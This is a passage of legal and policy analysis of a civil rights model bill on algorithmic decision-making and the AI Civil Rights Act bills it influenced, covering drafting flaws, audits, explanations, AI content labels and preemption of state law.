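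The drafters seem to have reversed each of the FTC's three conditions but kept the word "and" between them. An exact reversal would use "or", because the opposite of "all three are true" is "at least one is false". Of the eight possible combinations of true and false conditions, the FTC's test prohibits one and the model bill permits only one. The other six would be lawful under the FTC's test but unsafe under the bill.

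If one property company owns nearly all the rental housing in a small town and uses an algorithm to score every applicant, a tenant there can't reasonably avoid the algorithm. The company would therefore be breaking the law even if the algorithm were accurate, had no fairer alternative and approved her application. Under the FTC's test, the algorithm could pass if its benefits outweighed the injury to the people it rejected.

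The injury condition causes a similar problem. Losing a home is a substantial harm, and any screening tool is likely to refuse somebody. Read literally, Section 201 would make nearly all such tools unsafe, along with most algorithms used in lending and hiring. The company has to "reasonably conclude" that each condition holds, so an honest mistake would not be a violation. But no reasonable company could conclude that refusing people housing never harms them.

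This wording was probably an accident. The summary by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law describes a safe algorithm as one whose use "is not unfair or deceptive", which would be the FTC's ordinary test. Replacing "and" with "or" between the three conditions would mostly restore that meaning. The company would still have to do the weighing, whereas under existing law the FTC has to prove its case.

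The model bill would also still differ from the FTC's approach because it counts only benefits to the people the algorithm affects. The FTC counts benefits to consumers in general and to competition, and considers the paperwork and other costs of a remedy. If a screening tool keeps a violent tenant out of a building, it is debatable whether the bill would count the safety of neighbours the tool never scored.

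### Off-label use and dangerous activities

A developer may not knowingly offer an algorithm for a use that its pre-deployment evaluation didn't cover. The bill calls this "off-label use", a term from medicine. Doctors may prescribe a drug for an unapproved purpose, but its maker may not promote it for that purpose. Similarly, an employer that ranked job applicants by their tenant-screening scores would not violate this rule, though it would need its own evaluation for the new use.

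Section 201(f) would also forbid anyone to use a covered algorithm "to engage in an abnormally dangerous activity". The definition lists six factors, including how likely great harm is, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, and whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community. The factors closely follow those in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Under the *Restatement*, however, they are used to determine when someone must pay for damage despite having taken every care, and the activity itself remains legal.

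For example, a quarry that blasts rock near houses must pay for any damage to them, but it may keep blasting. The model bill would bar it from using a machine-learning system to control the explosions, even if the system made them safer. A court might exempt the quarry if it judged the work valuable enough, but requiring an audit and proof of safety would be better than a ban.

### Governance, appeals and human alternatives

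Every developer and deployer would need a governance programme of internal safeguards against foreseeable harm. Unlike the audit rule, this duty would vary with a company's size and resources and the cost of the available tools. Large businesses would also have to consult the communities an algorithm is likely to affect, train staff, review their practices every year and have an executive certify to the FTC that the company complies with the Act.

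A company counts as a large business if it crosses any one of the three thresholds. A ten-person start-up qualifies if its screening tool materially affects a million people. A supermarket chain with $250 million in revenue also qualifies, even if its only covered algorithm sorts job applications.

Section 204 tells the FTC to write rules, within two years of the Act's effective date, on when people can opt out of an algorithm and have a human decide instead. The FTC must consider the risk of harm, the cost and the effect on other people. It must also write rules for appeals to a human reviewer. The appeals must be free, timely and accessible, and the reviewers must be trained. Until the rules exist, the bill gives a rejected tenant no right to a human decision or to an appeal, and an FTC hostile to the Act could make both rights very narrow.

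The avoidability condition in Section 201 undercuts this careful arrangement. The property company in the small town could make its algorithm avoidable by offering a human review to anyone who asked. In effect, Section 201 would already require an opt-out wherever people have no real choice, even where one makes little sense, as with a bank's fraud detector, which would be useless if fraudsters could opt out.

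Companies may not retaliate against people who use their rights. But they may charge a different price if the difference is necessary and directly related to the value they get from the algorithm. A landlord who saves $30 in staff time on each automated application could argue for a $30 surcharge on manual ones, unless the FTC's rules prevented it.

### Consent to training data

A deployer could collect and use personal data only as far as necessary for the product someone asked for, or for one of fifteen permitted purposes, such as preventing fraud. A developer would generally need each person's express consent to use their data to develop a specific algorithm. The request would have to stand alone, refusing would have to be as easy as accepting, and silence wouldn't count as consent.

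The rule has large exceptions, because the bill's definition of personal data excludes publicly available information, de-identified data and most data about employees and job applicants. A chatbot company could train on public web pages without consent. A tenant-screening company could do the same with eviction records from public court files, but it would need consent to train on private rent payment records. Tenants who had fallen behind might well refuse, which would make the company's sample less accurate, since it would overstate how reliably tenants pay. Companies can also use personal data without consent for the evaluations and assessments in Section 102.

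### Notices and explanations

Companies would have to publish a long disclosure of their data practices and also give people a notice of at most 500 words when they first encounter a covered algorithm. The students in New York clicked through an average of 17 pages while looking for notices on employers' websites, and often didn't find one. A notice that comes with the application form is much harder to miss, though it would do little for a tenant who has nowhere else to apply.

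People could also request a free explanation of decisions such as a refused flat, a lost job or the interest rate on a loan. The explanation would have to give the reasons the algorithm produced that result for that person, identify at least the three most significant factors, and be "truthful, accurate, and scientifically valid".

With a simple scorecard, the company can just report where the applicant lost the most points. Identifying the main factors is harder when they interact. Suppose a model deducts 30 points for a late payment, 25 for an old debt, and 40 for the combination of a low income and a short job history, neither of which lowers the score alone. One common method changes one factor at a time and measures how far the score moves. A company using it would name income and job history (40 points each), then the late payment (30). Another method splits the joint effect equally,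 so the late payment comes first (30), then the debt (25), then income and job history (20 each). The applicant would hear about the debt only under the second method, though both methods describe the model correctly.

No current method can reliably show why a large language model ranked a CV eighth, and the explanation it generates when asked may have little to do with how it produced the ranking. If courts interpreted "scientifically valid" strictly, employers and landlords would have to use simpler models for these decisions. That might be a good result, but Congress should choose it openly. If Congress doesn't want that, the FTC could specify acceptable methods and require companies to name the one they used.

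### Labels on AI-generated content

A deployer that publishes AI-generated media for a commercial purpose would have to add a short disclaimer or a symbol with the letters "AI" in a circle. The file's metadata would have to identify the algorithm and the time of creation. Developers would have to provide a way to add the label and, where feasible, make it hard to remove.

This rule applies only to covered algorithms, which must play a part in a consequential action, although the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law describes it as covering any AI-generated content in a commercial setting. An AI-generated advert for a flat would need a label, but one for toothpaste probably wouldn't.

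The rule for elections also covers non-commercial publications that depict a candidate, imitate a candidate's voice or explain how to vote. A campaign group would have to label a synthetic video of its opponent, but a private citizen who made the same video for no money would be exempt under the bill's non-commercial exception.

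## Reception and influence on later bills

Five civil rights organisations endorsed the model bill on its release: the NAACP, the National Urban League, the National Action Network, the National Coalition on Black Civic Participation and the National Council of Negro Women. In statements published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, their leaders said more about the coming election than about hiring or housing. Derrick Johnson of the NAACP wanted Congress to act against deepfakes in campaign adverts and to require labels on AI content. Al Sharpton of the National Action Network and Melanie Campbell of the National Coalition also warned about false information. Only Marc Morial of the Urban League mentioned the software that most of the bill would regulate, such as mortgage and tenant-screening tools.

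By May 2024 the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law counted twenty endorsers. The bill seems to have received little press coverage. TheHub.news summarised the announcement, and Miller described the provisions without judging them. There also seems to have been little independent criticism, probably because a model bill with no sponsor posed no immediate threat to opponents of this kind of regulation. State legislation concerned them more, such as the Colorado law that ALEC's Morabito criticised.

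The Committee itself was more critical of Congress. In May 2024, Schumer and the three senators who ran the AI Insight Forums with him published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which called for a comprehensive privacy law and more money for running elections. Hewitt said the report had no substantive recommendations on civil rights and was less a roadmap than "a treadmill". The Committee also complained that the report ignored AI in policing, criminal justice and immigration enforcement, all of which the model bill covers, and urged Congress to enact protections like the model bill's.

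### The AI Civil Rights Act

Four months later, on 24 September 2024, Senators Ed Markey and Mazie Hirono introduced S. 5152, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), which shares much of the model bill's structure and wording. The Lawyers' Committee endorsed it, according to Free Press' *Congress Stop AI Discrimination*. In a Senate speech that November, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Markey announced support from 54 more organisations, including large labour unions, bringing the total to 80 "civil rights organizations and AI experts".

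Markey's bill, S. 5152, never left committee and lapsed when a new Congress convened in January 2025. By then, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had moved from promoting its own text, as it did in its May statement, to calling for legislation like Markey's. It did so in *Lawyers' Committee Recognizes House Taskforce AI Report Recommendations*, its response to a House task force report on AI.

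Markey reintroduced the bill on 2 December 2025 as S. 3308, with Hirono and three other Democrats. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York introduced a House version, H.R. 6356, the same day, and the U.S. Congress record lists 21 co-sponsors. *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), from the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, names dozens of endorsers, among them the AFL-CIO, the Teamsters and a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau. The NAACP, the Urban League and the National Action Network, three of the model bill's first five supporters, are also on the list.

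Neither bill has a Republican sponsor, a big handicap compared with ADPPA, which had support from both parties. In early September 2026, U.S. Congress records showed no action on S. 3308 since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, and none on H.R. 6356 since its referral to two House committees. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### The texts compared

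The last column of this table is based on a 23 September 2025 draft of the U.S. House bill, which the Lawyers' Committee posted. The version Clarke introduced ten weeks later may differ in places.

| Subject | Model bill (2023) | AI Civil Rights Act (2024) | House draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit before use | Company checks for plausible harm, then hires an auditor if it finds any | Same | Same |
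| Yearly audit | Required if harm was plausible | Required if the deployer identifies a harm | Same as 2024 |
| Finding of no plausible harm | Company keeps it for 5 years | Company also sends it to the FTC, with reasons | Same, but keeps it for 10 years |
| "Harm" | Any adverse effect that is more than trivial | Only effects tied to a protected characteristic, to force, coercion, harassment, intimidation or detention, or to a constitutional right | Same as 2024 |
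| Disparate impact | Shifting burden of proof; courts presume the algorithm is inseparable | Same, but silent on who must show a fairer alternative | Same as 2024 |
| Protected characteristics | Age missing | Adds age, veteran status, genetic information, medical conditions and any other class that federal law protects | Adds immigration and marital status |
| Duty of care | Algorithm must be "safe and effective", and people must be able to avoid it | List of standards; no avoidability condition | Same as 2024 |
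| Explanations | On request, with at least three main factors | FTC studies whether to require them | Same as 2024 |
| State penalties | $15,000 per violation or 4% of revenue | Same | Same |
| Private damages | $15,000 per violation or triple losses | Same | Same |
| FTC jurisdiction | Usual limits | Extends to banks, federal credit unions, airlines, common carriers and non-profits | Same as 2024 |
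| Limits on personal data | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on deceiving voters | Yes | No | No |
| Labels on AI content | Yes | No | No |
| Section 230 change | Yes | No | No |

Some of the changes fix plain drafting errors. The Online Civil Rights Act referred to exceptions to the FTC's powers that weren't in its text. Markey's 2024 bill replaces them with a working clause on jurisdiction, under which the FTC could sue a bank over its lending algorithm. The 2024 bill also makes clear that an audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest in the client, but it disqualifies anyone with a "contractor relationship" with the client, a term that covers every paid auditor. The 2025 draft corrects this error.

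Other changes settle some of the hard cases. An algorithm's maker is a developer only if it intended the algorithm for important decisions or such use was "reasonably likely". One employer's unusual prompt would no longer make a chatbot company a developer, though the company would have difficulty arguing that ranking CVs was an unlikely use. If nobody else qualifies as the developer, the employer is treated as the developer. The quarry with the blasting software is no longer covered, because the list of consequential actions no longer includes abnormally dangerous activities.

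A landlord with one flat may be worse off under Markey's bill than under the model bill. Markey's bill has no separate category for large businesses, and some duties that the model bill reserved for them apply to everyone. Before using a tenant-screening score, the landlord would have to consult "stakeholders", including the communities the score will affect.

### Two readings of "harm"

The new definition of harm removes the oddest results of the old one. For example, a college that uses machine learning to award extra scholarships wouldn't need an audit merely because some students get nothing. But the AI Civil Rights Act relies on the definition both to trigger audits and in Section 201, which requires a company to certify that its algorithm is "not likely to result in harm or disparate impact". It is hard to find a reading of "harm" that suits both uses.

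A property company's tool might approve 80% of applicants from one racial group and 60% from another. Section 101 makes this gap lawful if the company proves that it needs the tool and no fairer alternative exists. Whether the gap is also a harm depends on the phrase "on the basis of a protected characteristic", which the bill's definition of disparate impact uses for unintended effects. If the phrase means the same in the definition of harm, the refused applicants have been harmed and the company can't honestly sign the certificate. In that case, Section 201 takes away the defence that Section 101 allows.

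The company could reply that "harm or disparate impact" would be a strange phrase if harm already included disparate impact, so harm must mean something closer to deliberate discrimination. That reading would save its defence, but it would also mean that a company needn't hire an auditor when the only danger is an unintended gap between groups, which is the main thing the audits are for. The sponsors can't have wanted either result. They could avoid both by requiring an audit whenever a gap is plausible, and certification only that an *unjustified* gap is unlikely.

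The bill defines harm to include any adverse effect that involves detention, so no developer could truthfully certify a tool that helps judges decide whom to hold before trial. Congress may want to ban such tools, but it should do so explicitly.

The yearly check is weaker than the model bill's on any reading. A deployer needs an auditor only if its own preliminary assessment finds a harm that has already happened, and a landlord who doesn't record applicants' race is unlikely to find one. The new filing rule helps a little, because the landlord must tell the FTC how they checked, and an official who read the filing could see that they had never compared racial groups. It is less clear that outsiders could see this, because the bill would have the FTC publish each "impact assessment" it receives but doesn't say whether that includes a short finding of no harm.

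Markey's bill also drops the requirement that the auditor report what the developer did to look for a less discriminatory alternative, although the report must still cover "alternative practices" that would prevent harm. Rejected applicants would miss this information, especially because the bill doesn't say who must prove in court that an alternative exists. A judge would probably put that burden on the applicant, since plaintiffs normally have to prove their case. The applicant could argue that the burden should fall on the company, because the company has the code.

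### Public agencies and the right to sue

The model bill doesn't make clear whether a police department that uses a risk tool is a deployer. The 2025 draft comes close to excluding such departments, which is the wrong result. It defines a deployer as a person that uses a covered algorithm "for a commercial act", meaning for money or something else of value. A city that sells electricity might qualify, but a police department probably wouldn't, because it doesn't charge for patrols. An excluded department would have none of a deployer's duties, though the software's vendor would still have a developer's duties.

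The same draft greatly expands the list of government decisions that count as consequential to include, for example, closing polling stations, cutting early voting hours and adding grounds for removing people from voter rolls. Election offices make these decisions, and they don't act commercially either, so the longer list would bind few of the bodies it seems meant to cover. Adding government agencies to the definition of deployer would fix this.

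Markey's AI Civil Rights Act narrows who can sue. The model bill gives the right to any "person", which in federal statutes normally includes organisations, while Markey's bill gives it to an "individual", defined as a natural person. A fair housing group that spent money investigating a screening tool could no longer sue in its own name and would need to find a rejected tenant. But Markey's bill also protects the right to sue by stating that a court, not an arbitrator, decides whether the ban on forced arbitration applies. Many contracts give arbitrators that decision, so without this clause a company could delay a case for months.

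Neither version defines a "violation", so the property company's exposure would be as hard to predict as under the model bill.

### What the sponsors left out

Markey's speech and the 2025 announcement contain no explanation for the omissions. The simplest explanation is that other bills already covered the same subjects. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had their own proposal on Section 230, members had introduced several bills on AI in elections, and Congress was working on a general privacy law. A narrower bill also has fewer opponents. The cuts removed much of what the model bill's first endorsers had praised, including the labels Johnson had asked for.

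The AI Civil Rights Act's biggest concession to companies is leaving out a right to an explanation. In May 2024 the Committee listed this right among the protections Congress should enact. The bill would instead give the FTC 18 months to study whether one is feasible, including what current technology can do. A study is defensible for large language models, but harder to justify for simple scorecards, which lenders can already explain.

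Markey's reintroduced bill would still give people a short notice about the algorithm. GBH's *Unacceptable Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the bill would also let people appeal an AI decision to a human, but they could do so only after the FTC wrote the rules. The FTC would have two years to write them, as in the model bill.

### How much the model bill influenced it

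The wording is the best evidence of the model bill's influence. The sections on discrimination and evaluations have the same numbers and titles in both texts, and the lists of consequential actions are in the same order. Some of the overlap could have come from ADPPA, but both texts also ban off-label use and presume that an algorithm is inseparable, and ADPPA does neither. The presumption goes back to the draft that the Committee wrote with Free Press Action in 2019.

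Markey's bill also contains wording that fits the model bill better than its own provisions. Section 102 requires developers to consider each year whether an algorithm "remains safe and effective", but no section requires it to be safe and effective to begin with. The phrase belongs to the model bill's duty of care. Another clause, about old versions of a company's public disclosure, describes it as a disclosure about personal data. That is accurate for the model bill, but the disclosure in Markey's bill is about compliance with the whole Act. Someone writing from scratch would have had no reason to include either phrase, so Markey's staff almost certainly worked from the model bill or an earlier draft of it.

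The Committee's public statements are vaguer. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025) said that the sponsors introduced the 2025 bill "in partnership with" it, and its campaign page, *AI Civil Rights Act*, describes the bill as "championed by" the Committee. Both phrases could describe a group that wrote the bill or one that only lobbied for it. Free Press reports Markey as saying that he crafted the bill. Neither Committee page mentions the model bill, and neither the Committee nor the sponsors seem to have said publicly that one text came from the other. This silence does little to weaken the textual evidence, since senators rarely advertise that an outside group supplied their wording.

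Senator Markey may have relied on the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law more for his bill's text than for the idea. He had already sponsored the Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act, which David Brody of the Committee welcomed as the "strong roadmap for digital justice" that the country needed, according to the Committee's *Online Civil Rights Bill Would Reduce Online Racial Discrimination*. The Committee later named that act as one of the model bill's sources. Even without the model bill, Markey would quite possibly have introduced some bill on biased algorithms, though probably a different one.

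### Other bills with the same ancestors

The American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan privacy proposal of 2024, at first included rules on discriminatory algorithms and impact assessments, as the model bill does. But both drew on ADPPA, so they would resemble each other even if the proposal's drafters had never read the model bill. The similarity is therefore much weaker evidence of influence than it would be without a shared source.

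The Lawyers' Committee appears to have had little influence on the American Privacy Rights Act. Six months after the model bill came out, House negotiators were cutting the kind of provision it was meant to promote. In June 2024, the Committee urged House members to vote against a new draft unless the civil rights provisions were restored. The blogger Dissent (2024) reposted its statement in *Lawyers' Committee Opposes New Draft of American Privacy Rights Act*.

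Colorado's 2024 law on AI looks more likely to have drawn on the model bill, but the terms they share could have come from an earlier bill. The law places duties on "developers" and "deployers" of systems used in "consequential decisions". California's Assembly Bill 331 had used all of those terms in early 2023, and the Committee names that bill among its own sources. Colorado's law also lacks the features that would link it more clearly to the model bill. It doesn't require an independent auditor, and it leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, while arguments over rewriting it continued.

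### Room for state laws

When Markey and Clarke relaunched their bill, Republicans were considering a moratorium on state AI laws as part of the annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk. The National Conference of State Legislatures reported that 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 AI-related measures in 2025. Markey and Clarke's bill would instead set a floor for states to build on, according to Whitford (2025) in *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch*.

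The model bill has no general clause on state law. Courts would usually let a stricter state rule stand, unless a company couldn't obey both laws or the state rule interfered with the federal one. The second exception is open to interpretation. If the FTC decided that small landlords needn't offer a human alternative to a screening score, but a state required one, a landlord could argue that the state was upsetting a balance that Congress had told the FTC to strike.

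The AI Civil Rights Act would make that claim much harder to win. The 2024 version preserves duties under state and local law, and the 2025 draft adds that no rule under the Act may "lessen the stringency" of what a state agency requires. But these clauses only govern how courts read the Act, so they wouldn't protect state laws from a separate moratorium. If Congress passed a moratorium but not the AI Civil Rights Act, a rejected tenant would have to rely on general discrimination law, and in most places no one would have to test the screening tool.
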